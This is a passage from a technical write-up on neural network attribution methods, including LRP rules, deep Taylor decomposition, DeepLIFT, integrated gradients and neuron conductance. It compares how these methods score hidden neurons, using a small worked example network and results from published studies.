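Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tried choosing β separately for each neuron. They wanted β/(1+β) to match the ratio of negative to positive contributions, N/P, where N and P are the sizes of the two totals. Solving this gives β = N/(P − N), which for g2 is 3. The fractions then become 4 and −3, the same as LRP-0's, and without biases this is true for any active neuron. They capped β at 3, so the rule would differ from LRP-0 only where the cancellation is worse than in g2. (Their printed solution appears to have a sign error that makes the denominator P + N, which would give a smaller β.)

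### The z+ rule as a repeated sign test

Since ReLU activations are never negative, the z+ rule keeps the contributions from inputs with positive weights, drops the rest, and rescales those it keeps so that they sum to R_k. This applies the sign test at every layer, but also takes into account the size of each contribution.

A path carries relevance under z+ only if every weight on it is positive. For class A on the example input, the only such open path is x1 → h1 → g1 → A, so it gets all 5 of the relevance. The path through h3 has two negative weights whose product is positive, but z+ drops it at the first negative weight.

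Both of h3's outgoing weights are negative, so z+ gives it zero relevance for every class and input. LRP-0 gives it +3 for A and −3 for B. If the target is the logit difference zA − zB, z+ still gives h3 zero relevance, while LRP-0 gives it +6.

The z+ rule also loses most of the difference between the two classes. For class B, it gives h1, h2 and h3 relevances of 3, 1 and 0. One layer down, the inputs x1 and x2 get 5 and 0 for class A, and 4 and 0 for class B. The two explanations become identical if each is scaled to sum to 1, as heatmaps often are. LRP-0 gives x1 and x2 relevances of 3 and 2 for class A, and 6 and −2 for class B.

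The z+ rule also gives positive contributions the wrong sign when the output is negative. If a logit of −2 is the sum of +3 and −5, z+ assigns the whole −2 to the neuron that contributed +3, so that neuron appears to oppose the class it supported.

### Excitation backpropagation and guided backpropagation

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) describes excitation backpropagation as a heatmap method that uses the z+ rule. The contrastive version of the method reverses the last layer's weights and subtracts, as CLRP2 does, so class A again gives +5 to g1 and −5 to g2. The lower layers use plain z+, so h1 gets +5, h2 gets −5 and h3 still gets zero.

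Guided backpropagation instead modifies the gradient. At each ReLU, it blocks the signal if the neuron is inactive, as the ordinary gradient does, or if the signal coming back from above is negative. For class A, g1, g2 and g3 receive signals of 2, −1 and −3, and only the 2 gets through. The next layer receives 4 at h1, −2 at h2, 0 at h3 and 2 at h4. The ReLUs there block the signal at h2 because it is negative and the signal at h4 because the neuron is inactive.

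Unlike z+, guided backpropagation can pass a signal through a negative weight, but it blocks the signal at the next ReLU if the total there is negative. For class B, h3 therefore receives −1, which its own ReLU then blocks. The method still can't identify h3 as support for class A because it blocks the negative signal at g2.

### The deep Taylor justification

The z+ rule also has a mathematical derivation, called deep Taylor decomposition, from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, give a short version of the argument. They start with a single ReLU neuron and look for a root point, a nearby set of inputs where the neuron's output falls to zero. The neuron is linear between that point and the actual input, so its output splits exactly into one term per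 input:

a_k = Σ_j w_jk (a_j − ã_j)

where ã_j is input j's value at the root point. Many root points are possible, so the method fixes a direction v and moves from the actual input along it until the output reaches zero. The share of each input is then

v_j w_jk / Σ_i v_i w_ik · a_k

We get the z+ rule by setting v_j to a_j for inputs with positive weights and to zero for the others. This lowers the excitatory inputs and leaves the inhibitory ones unchanged. No input becomes negative, which is appropriate when the inputs are themselves ReLU activations. The derivation requires a bias of zero or less, because otherwise the neuron might still be active after all the excitatory inputs reach zero.

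For g2, which computes ReLU(4h2 − h3), different directions lead to different root points and different shares of its activation of 1:

| Rule | Root point (h2, h3) | Share of h2 | Share of h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | +4 | −3 |
| γ = 1 | (0.6, 2.4) | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| z+ | (0.75, 3) | +1 | 0 |
| w² | (0.765, 3.059) | +0.94 | +0.06 |

The w² rule, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues propose for inputs that can take any value, moves along the weights to the nearest root. It gives h3 a small positive share even though h3 inhibits g2, because reaching that root means raising h3 slightly. The z+ rule gives h3 no share because its root keeps h3 at 3. In effect, it treats the inhibition as fixed and explains why g2 was active despite it.

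To extend the argument to several layers, they write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor c_j and treat c_j as constant. They argue that c_j is approximately constant because changing one activation only slightly changes a sum over many neurons.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) object that this theory doesn't restrict the root points enough to justify any particular rule. They prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the result is the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the root, so the method has no advantage over gradients. If the root points move with the input, the result also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation.

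They also show that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network's gradient is constant. The usual rules don't check for this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points explicitly for 1,000 inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network, and at many of these points the gradient differed from the gradient at the original input. Some root points gave the same output as the original input, so moving to them could not explain the output.

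An untrained network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the problem affects trained classifiers. A smooth activation function would remove the boundaries between regions, but the expansion would then need higher-order derivatives, whose order would grow with the number of layers.

The objection seems right about the theory. The four root points for g2 all satisfy the basic equation, but h3's share ranges from −3 to +0.06, so the derivation is not a reason to believe that h3 contributed nothing. z+ could still work well as a rule without a derivation.

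### Why z+ explanations lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf give a more general explanation for why Gu and colleagues got near-identical heatmaps for different classes. Under z+, each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns any starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class we choose to explain can then change the size of the result but not its pattern.

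Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the left neuron has 70% after one layer, 58% after two and 50.5% after five. If it all starts at the right neuron, the left neuron has 49.5% after five layers. The starting point has almost no effect by then because each step averages the relevances.

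If each neuron instead passes 150% to the neuron below it and −50% to the other, the shares still add up to 100%, but after five layers the neurons have 1,650% and −1,550% of the relevance, with the larger value on the side where the relevance started. When a neuron passes a share s downward and 1 − s to the other, the difference between the two neurons' relevances is multiplied by 2s − 1 at each layer. The difference shrinks when both shares are positive and grows when one is negative. Negative shares therefore prevent the collapse, but they can also produce the huge, opposite relevances that the gentler rules were meant to avoid.

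Real networks mix relevance less evenly. The theorem excludes some cases, such as a limiting matrix with orthogonal columns, and convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron connects only to a small patch. To measure the effect, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf replaced the relevances near the output with random vectors, passed them backward and compared the directions of the resulting vectors. They did this for 200 images on each of three classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

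Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Convergence was weaker on VGG-16 for the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged, so having some negative relevance isn't enough to prevent convergence. Larger values of α and β could prevent it, but the heatmaps became noisy.

Sixt and colleagues also compared the heatmaps for an image's true class and a random class. They measured the similarity of the two heatmaps with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. The scores were close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

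DeepLIFT shows that it matters whether negative relevance can become positive. The method divides up the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight, as with h3 under LRP-0. When Sixt and colleagues removed this sign change from DeepLIFT, it converged too.

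### What the randomisation tests measure

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for heatmap methods in 2018. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. If the network's outputs change completely but the heatmap doesn't, the heatmap can't explain those outputs. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation failed the check. Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods also failed, including the z+ rule, whose heatmaps barely changed even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised.

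Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, defended these methods against the randomisation test. On ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on it but beat three gradient-based methods at finding image regions that lowered the class score when blurred.

One explanation they give is that the randomisation test favours noise. A method scores well when two heatmaps have low similarity, and two unrelated random patterns are very dissimilar. A method that produced random heatmaps would therefore get an excellent score, and noisy gradients get some of the same advantage.

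They also argue that a good explanation should keep some of its structure after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of upper layers can make the grass relevant. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When they randomised a late layer of a ResNet-34, its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so an unchanged heatmap was partly correct.

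A third argument is that strongly active regions tend to stay relevant when the layers above are random. If two groups have the same number of neurons, and every activation in one is at least ten times every activation in the other, then by their theorem the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted, positive sum.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check that randomisation has some effect. But the arguments don't apply to the comparison between classes, which doesn't change the network's weights. If the explanations of classes A and B look the same in the same trained network, neither noise nor surviving structure can account for the similarity. The defence also concerns the tests rather than the deep Taylor derivation.

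A heatmap can highlight the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer. Arras and colleagues had found that z+ did well at highlighting the right object for a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, and suggested that the convergence problem might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps changed with the question, but hardly changed when the researchers kept the question and explained a wrong answer instead. They attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features below the final layers, so the activations already indicate which object the question is about.

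### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer another explanation of these results in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that methods that filter out negative signals tend to reconstruct the input. Their explanation also covers guided backpropagation, which is not a simple product of matrices.

In a layer of many neurons with random weights, the active neurons are those whose weight vectors point roughly the same way as the input. Adding those vectors with positive coefficients gives a vector close to the input's direction, while mixing positive and negative coefficients makes much of it cancel. With positive coefficients, the backward signal aligns with the activations in each layer, which improves the alignment in the layer below. This happens even when the weights are random, so the heatmap changes little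 when they are randomised.

The theory predicts that removing weights should do more damage than randomising them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to neurons in the fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The heatmaps lost much of their content, which Zheng and colleagues present as evidence against the rank-one account. They take that account to imply that heatmaps survive any change to the upper layers. That inference seems too strong, because the rank-one theorem depends on mixing between neurons, and removing nearly all the weights leaves little mixing.

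Their evidence against the argument from large activations is more direct. They started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of the active neurons in a layer. In the higher layers, both produced almost the same heatmap as the full method, so large activations can't be the main reason for the stability.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps show which information in the input the network used, rather than how much each pixel supported the class. If they are right, using this relevance to rank hidden neurons is a problem, because relevance that aligns with the activations would mostly reproduce a ranking by activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that activation was a very poor guide to the effect of removing a filter.

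### Using different rules in different layers

A common compromise is to use LRP-0 near the output, where it helps to distinguish the classes, and a smoother rule in the lower layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the fully connected layers combined with the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. The heatmaps changed with the class, even when the rule in the convolutional layers was z+.

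The improvement is limited, according to Sixt and colleagues. On VGG-16, the relevance from the fully connected layers can strengthen some regions of the heatmap and weaken others, but z+ determines the pattern within each region. If the last convolutional layer is an 8-by-8 grid, changing the class can only change the brightness of 64 overlapping areas. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the mixture didn't prevent the convergence.

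In the example network, using LRP-0 for the last layer and z+ below it gives 6, −1 and 0 for h1, h2 and h3. This restores some of the evidence against A, but not h3's contribution. Using z+ for the last layer and LRP-0 below it gives 6.67, −1.67 and 0. The path from h3 to class A has a negative weight in both layers, so using z+ in either one gives h3 a score of 0. Using LRP-0 for the last layer and γ = 1 below it gives 6.86, −2.46 and +0.6, so h3 appears as support for A.

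Binder, Weber and colleagues used a mixture of this last kind for some of their VGG-16 heatmaps, applying LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the γ rule in the convolutional layers. They varied γ from 1 to 0.01 between layers.

Relative attributing propagation, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead scores each unit by its influence relative to other units. A negative score means that the unit is comparatively unimportant, not that it is evidence against the class, as a negative relevance is under LRP-0. Sixt and colleagues didn't test the method, so their results don't show whether it also converges.

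### How large the relevances can get

The αβ rule at least puts a limit on the relevances that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove this for what they call LRP-β, which is the αβ rule with α = 1 + β. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, then after t layers the positive relevances sum to at most

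2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

and the negative relevances sum to no less than

−2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1)

With β = 0, which is the z+ rule, every relevance stays between 0 and 1. In the example with β = 1, a starting relevance of 5 and two layers, the positive relevances sum to +25, below their limit of +40, and the negative relevances sum to −20, which is their limit. The limits become too loose to be much use as layers are added. After ten layers with β = 1, the positive limit is more than 500,000 times the starting relevance.

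The corresponding bound for gradients multiplies the norms of the weights in every layer. The paper uses this difference to explain why LRP heatmaps converge faster than gradients when averaged over altered copies of an image. To test this, it compares two separate averages for each of 1,000 images. On ResNet-50 with 25 noisy copies per average, the median distance between the two averages was 447 times larger for squared gradients than for z+, and 69 times larger than for β = 1.

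Most of that gap comes from the scale of the numbers. After the averages were normalised to the same length, the ratio was only 2.2 for z+ and 1.0 for β = 1. Stability is also a weak argument for z+, because a method that produces nearly the same result for every class tends to look stable. The paper links the bounds to LRP's low sensitivity to weight randomisation.

The best settings for heatmaps can differ from those for identifying neurons. In the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis*, tests that removed the most relevant pixels gave worse results when β was too high or γ too low. For one image transformer, the paper shows γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as suitable. In the example network, γ = 1,000 would give h3 a relevance of less than one millionth, nearly the same as under z+.

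### Choosing a rule for ranking neurons

A heatmap mainly has to show a person where to look, and blurring and pixel-removal tests give good evidence that the smoother rules do this well. The γ rule, or a mixture that uses LRP-0 near the output, is a reasonable choice. Using z+ in every layer is a poor choice for comparing classes.

LRP-0 is the better starting point for ranking hidden neurons because it keeps both the sign of a neuron's contribution and the paths through other neurons' negative weights. All the tests above scored pixels, so this advice is based on the mathematics and the example, not on direct comparisons of neuron rankings. It is most reliable in the last few layers, where the relevances have passed through few near-cancellations.

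LRP-0 becomes noisy in earlier layers, so the calculation is worth repeating there with a small ε and with a moderate γ, such as 0.1 or 1. If a neuron keeps its sign and approximate rank under every rule, near-cancellations are probably not responsible for its position. In the example, LRP-0, ε = 1 and γ = 1 all rank h1 first, h3 second and h2 last, with h2 negative. A neuron whose rank depends on the rule should be included in the removal tests, whichever rule ranks it highest.

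The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives the same order but misleadingly makes h1 and h2 look equally strong. Guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and z+ are poor choices even for one layer of the pass, because they can give a score of zero to a neuron that decides the class by inhibiting another. It is important to check which rules a software library's preset uses, especially for convolutional layers, before treating a zero as evidence that a neuron didn't matter.

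## Neurons at zero: inactive units, thresholds and baselines

Under LRP-0, an inactive neuron has zero relevance because its activation is zero. Removing the neuron by setting its activation to zero also changes nothing. On the input (1, 2), h4 and g3 are inactive, so they have zero relevance and no removal effect for either class.

Both zeros are correct, but they only mean the neuron passed nothing forward. The weight from g3 to class A is −3, so every unit of activation in g3 would have lowered class A's score by 3. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, make the general point that a ReLU can carry information even when it doesn't fire. In the example, that information accounts for most of h3's contribution to class A.

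### What h3 does by keeping g3 off

Removing h3 lowers zA by 9, which flips the prediction. If we hold g3 at zero during the removal, zA falls by only 3, to 2·3 − 4 = 2. This drop comes through g2 and equals h3's relevance. The other 6 points come through g3, which receives +2 from h1 and −3 from h3, so it switches on when h3 is removed. LRP-0 leaves out these 6 points because g3 has no relevance to pass down.

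Lowering h3 gradually shows where the 6 comes from. As h3 goes from 3 to 2, zA falls by 1 point. Below 2, g3 is on and zA falls by 4 points for each unit of h3, which adds 8 points for a total drop of 9. LRP-0 multiplies the slope at the starting point, 1, by the whole activation, 3, and gets 3.

For a neuron j in the layer just below the last hidden layer, the pre-activations from the original run are enough to calculate the full effect:

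removal effect of j on z_c = Σ_k w_kc · [a_k − ReLU(z_k − a_j w_jk)]

For h3, the term for g2 is −1 · (1 − 4) = +3 and the term for g3 is −3 · (0 − 2) = +6. If an inactive neuron has a non-zero term, j was keeping it inactive. Removing a neuron further back changes several layers in turn, so the calculation needs a new forward pass.

The 6 also depends on h1, which supplies the +2 that would switch g3 on. If h1 has already been removed, removing h3 lowers zA by only 3, from −1 to −4. So it is unclear how much of the 6 to credit to h3 alone.

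It can be hard to tell what an inactive neuron in a trained network is responding to. People often interpret neurons by searching for inputs that activate them most strongly, but such inputs contain very little of whatever inhibits the neuron. *What is Missing?* (2026) therefore proposes searching for the input that minimizes the pre-activation. For non-negative inputs, the pre-activation of g3 is x1 − x2, so this search would lead to a large x2 and a small x1. Attribution methods can also identify features that inhibit a neuron, but according to the paper, attributions are noisy and a negative score doesn't by itself prove that the neuron encodes an absence.

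### Saturation and DeepLIFT

LRP-0 gives h3 too little credit, but it can also give a neuron none at all. The two backup neurons from the first section, here called u and v, feed the output

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v)

At u = v = 1 the ReLU is off, so the gradient and LRP-0 give both neurons a score of zero, even though the output depends on at least one of them being active. The output has saturated, meaning it no longer responds to small changes in the neurons that brought it to its current value.

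Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network like this one to motivate DeepLIFT. The user chooses the reference input for the comparison, and running the network on it gives every neuron a reference activation. The contributions of a layer must then add up to the difference in the output:

Σ_j C_j = Δz_c = z_c − z_c⁰

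An early version in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) divides contributions in much the same way as LRP-0, but with differences from the reference in place of activations. The 2017 version describes the calculation with multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it, so it is like a slope measured over a large step. Multipliers combine through the layers like slopes in the chain rule. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses

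m = (change in activation) / (change in pre-activation)

In the saturation example with a reference of u = v = 0, the ReLU's pre-activation goes from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so m = −1 / −2 = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so u contributes (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) · 1 = 0.5. The input v also contributes 0.5, and together they account for the rise in y from 0 to 1.

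The Rescale rule also avoids jumps at thresholds. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). Below x = 10, LRP-0 gives x no relevance. At x = 10.01, the neuron's activation is only 0.01, but LRP-0 gives x a relevance of 10.01 and the bias a relevance of −10. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives x a contribution of 0.01 and the bias no contribution.

However, it doesn't recover the missing 6 points for h3. With a zero reference and no biases, every reference activation in the example network is zero. The multipliers of g1 and g2 are 1. The pre-activation of g3 moves from 0 to −1 but its activation stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0. The contributions of h1 to h4 are therefore 8, −6, 3 and 0, the same as under LRP-0.

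### Separating the positive and negative parts

DeepLIFT has a second rule for ReLUs, called RevealCancel, which can pass a contribution through g3. It splits the change in pre-activation into a positive part p and a negative part n, then measures what each does to the activation, both on its own and after the other. If f is the ReLU and z⁰ is the reference pre-activation,

Δa⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + p) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + p + n) − f(z⁰ + n)]

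Δa⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + n) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + p + n) − f(z⁰ + p)]

For g3, p is 2 and n is −3. The positive part raises the activation by 2 when added first and by 0 when added after the negative part, for an average of +1. The negative part has no effect when added first but lowers the activation by 2 when added after the positive part, for an average of −1. These averages add up to g3's actual change of zero. DeepLIFT still passes both on to the logit, where the weight of −3 turns them into contributions of −3 for h1 and +3 for h3.

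| Through | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | +7 | −1 | 0 |
| g2 | 0 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| g3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | +4 | −3.5 | +4.5 |

The total is still 5, but h3 now ranks first. Half of the 6 points goes to h3, and the other half is deducted from h1 because it was pushing g3 to switch on. These scores are the exact Shapley values of the three neurons with zero as the baseline, because each neuron in the second hidden layer has at most one positive and one negative contribution here. In a larger network, the positive and negative parts each combine many neurons, and RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values.

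Whether h3 deserves this credit is partly a matter of taste. The function min(a, b) equals a − ReLU(a − b). With a = 1 and b = 3, the ReLU is off because b is large, so b has the same role as h3. The Rescale rule gives a the whole output of 1, and RevealCancel gives a and b half each. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the Rescale result misleading, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the preference "somewhat subjective" for the same function. If the aim is to find the neurons a classification depends on, RevealCancel is better, because setting b to zero would reduce the output to 0.

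RevealCancel can also give credit to noise. Some ReLUs have a threshold that filters out weak, accidental matches, and when such a neuron stays off, it seems right to give its inputs no credit. Shrikumar and colleagues compared attribution methods on artificial DNA sequences. They inserted copies of two short patterns and trained a network to detect, among other things, whether a sequence contained both. Integrated gradients, Rescale and gradient times input sometimes missed one of the patterns, although the answer required both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Using it in the convolutional layers too made the scores noisier, probably because the neurons that stay off there have mostly received chance matches.

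"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested each method on MNIST by using it to choose up to 157 pixels to erase so that one digit would look like another. Erasing the pixels chosen by RevealCancel changed the network's preference between the two digits most. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation and threshold problems were uncommon in that network.

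### Integrated gradients over a hidden layer

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, but it adds up small steps instead of taking one large one. Applied to a hidden layer with activations a and baseline activations a′, it gives neuron j

R_j = (a_j − a′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_c/∂a_j dt

with the slope taken at the point a′ + t(a − a′). The shares sum to the logit at a minus the logit at a′, a property called completeness. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so u and v again get 0.5 each.

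With a baseline of zero for h1 to h4, the path runs through the activations 2t, t, 3t and 0. The pre-activations of g1, g2 and g3 are then 3t, t and −t. None of them changes sign after t = 0, so the slopes stay at 4, −6, 1 and 2, and the shares are 8, −6, 3 and 0. The slopes stay constant in any ReLU network without biases, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number multiplies every later pre-activation by the same number, so no unit switches on or off. The extra computation therefore gives the same result as LRP-0, and it misses the 6 points because g3 stays off along the whole path.

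Biases can change this. Suppose g3 has a bias of +0.5. On the actual input its pre-activation is −0.5, so it is still off and neither zA nor LRP-0 changes. Along the path its pre-activation is 0.5 − t, so g3 is on for the first half. The slope for h3 averages 2.5 instead of 1, which raises h3's share to 7.5, and h1's share falls to 5. The three shares sum to 6.5, the difference between zA on the input (5) and at the baseline (−1.5).

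The baseline can have an even larger effect. A baseline that keeps h1, h2 and h4 at their actual values and sets only h3 to zero gives h3 all 9 points.

The mathematical guarantees for integrated gradients don't determine which baseline to use, because they all take the baseline as given. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal shares to inputs with identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they use other sets of axioms to uniquely characterize the method in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

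### Neuron conductance

Setting a hidden layer to zero may put it in a state that no input produces. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this by choosing the baseline among the inputs, for example a black image, and moving from there to the actual input. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through a given neuron:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂z_c/∂a_j) · (∂a_j/∂x_i) dt

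They found it slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to remove the sum over inputs, which leaves

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂z_c/∂a_j) · (da_j/dt) dt

In practice, we divide the path into steps, multiply the neuron's slope by the change in its activation at each step, and add up the results. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this version to find important neurons in a language model that scores how well documents match a search query.

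Conductance can give a nonzero score to a neuron that is inactive on the input. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the baseline is (2, 1), which the network puts in class B. Neuron g3 falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 on the input, so its conductance for zA is −3 · (0 − 1) = +3. The conductances of g1 and g2 are −8 and +4. The three sum to −1, which is the change in zA from 6 at the baseline to 5 on the input.

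The table compares the shares of h1 to h4 under different methods and baselines.

| Method and baseline | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, or Rescale or integrated gradients from zero | 8 | −6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| RevealCancel from zero | 4 | −3.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients with only h3 at zero | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Conductance from the input (2, 1) | −5 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

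In the last row, h3 gets no share because its activation stays at 3 along the whole path, and h2 gets a positive share because its activation falls. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a similar result for input features, where a feature with a large score under one baseline can be irrelevant under another.

All of these rows are correct, because they answer different questions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) states that a baseline should be an uninformative input with a score near zero. Such a baseline is suited to explaining what built up the score, while an input from a rival class is suited to explaining what separates the two cases. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several baselines when no single one is obvious.

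Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception image classifier by removing the filters with the highest conductance for each of 100 images. On average, removing 3.7 filters changed the prediction, and only three images needed more than ten. When single filters were removed, the fall in the class score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation times gradient, which is LRP-0 in a ReLU network. They consider this comparison biased because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient, but that similarity is an advantage for predicting the effect of removing a single neuron. Part of the gap may also come from different baselines, since conductance measured the difference from a baseline input while the test turned filters off completely.

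They also used conductance to select filters for a simple classifier distinguishing five ImageNet classes. With five filters, average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% for conductance, 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation alone.

In an MNIST network, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje took the tenth of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image and set them all to those values at once. This matched the baseline used for the neurons' scores. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was about 256 for conductance and 255 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline. Conductance may have done no better because a black image is all zeros, so few gates flip along the path if the biases are small. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in the fully connected layers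 had an error of 146 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance. In the first layer, all the methods had similar errors, between 422 and 459.

DeepLIFT can give different scores to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function, while integrated gradients always gives the same scores.

### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave out the multiplication by the activation. Their internal influence is the average slope over a chosen distribution of inputs P:

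χ_j = ∫ (∂z_c/∂a_j) P(x) dx

When P is a single input, this is the sensitivity, which can be non-zero even for inactive neurons. For class A, it is 2 for h4 and −3 for g3, so zA would rise if h4 became active and fall if g3 did. P can also be all the images of a class, or the points on a line from a baseline to an input.

To test the measure, they kept only the neurons in one layer of VGG16 with the most positive and most negative influence on a class, then used the reduced network to recognise that class. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaws, and the reduced one recognised 71%. Selecting neurons by activation gave 21%. Recognition of the other four classes also improved, with no false positives. They chose the number of positive and negative neurons that gave the best recall, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

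Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a neuron's activation goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals that activation, the neuron's influence is +1 although it lowered the output by 1. A ReLU's activation can't be negative, but the same problem can arise when it is lower than at the baseline. In a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, the correlation between internal influence and the effect of removing a filter was −0.43, compared with 0.88 for conductance.

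Leino and colleagues reply that a measure of sensitivity need not add up to the output. That seems right, but it also means internal influence shouldn't be used to rank neurons by their contribution on one input. It is more useful for finding inactive neurons that could have changed the result.

### Off on this input, or dead

An inactive neuron matters to a classification only if it could have been active. To check this, we can run the network on many inputs and count how often the neuron's gate opens. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) gives similar counts for every neuron of a language model over about 20 million tokens (word fragments). A single input that opens the gate, as (2, 1) does for h4 and g3, proves that the neuron isn't dead.

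If the gate stays shut on n randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it opens on fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. For 10,000 images, that is 0.03%. Proving that a neuron is dead requires an upper limit on its pre-activation. A simple limit is the bias plus the largest value that each weighted input can take. If this limit is zero or less, the neuron can never switch on, but a positive limit doesn't prove that it can. For example, suppose we add a neuron g4 = ReLU(h2 − h3) to the example network, where x1 and x2 are never negative. Its pre-activation is never positive, so it is dead. But the simple limit is positive because it combines a large h2 with an h3 of zero, which can't happen together.

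A dead neuron can be left out of any ranking, and deleting it changes no classification. Training won't normally revive it, because its gradients are zero on every training input. It can still distort a removal test if removing another neuron turns it on. For example, if g4 has a weight of −3 to class A, removing h3 turns g4 on and zA falls by 12 instead of 9, even though g4 has no effect on any real input. It is best to delete dead neurons before removing others, and to check that any neuron turned on by a removal also turns on for real inputs.

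A neuron that is off on this input but active on others should stay in the analysis. Its relevance of zero is correct as a share of the signal, but it also helps to compare its activation here with its usual activation. Over the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), g3 and h4 both average 0.5. Raising g3 to 0.5 would lower zA by 1.5, and raising h4 to 0.5 would increase it by 1. So relative to their average activations, g3 being off raised class A's score and h4 being off lowered it.

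### Negative pre-activations in other networks

All of this relies on ReLU turning every negative pre-activation into zero. Most current language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which give small negative outputs for negative pre-activations. At −1, GELU outputs about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. If g3 used GELU, it would add about 0.48 to zA on the example input, because its activation and weight would both be negative.

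These small values can matter a great deal. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) took neurons whose pre-activations are distributed very differently from a bell curve and set only their negative pre-activations to zero in three language models. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. Changing just 1% also caused large drops on grammar tests. Raising perplexity by the same amount with ordinary neurons meant changing 20% to 50% of each layer, and this barely lowered grammar scores. OPT, a ReLU-based model, had no comparable structure among its negative pre-activations.

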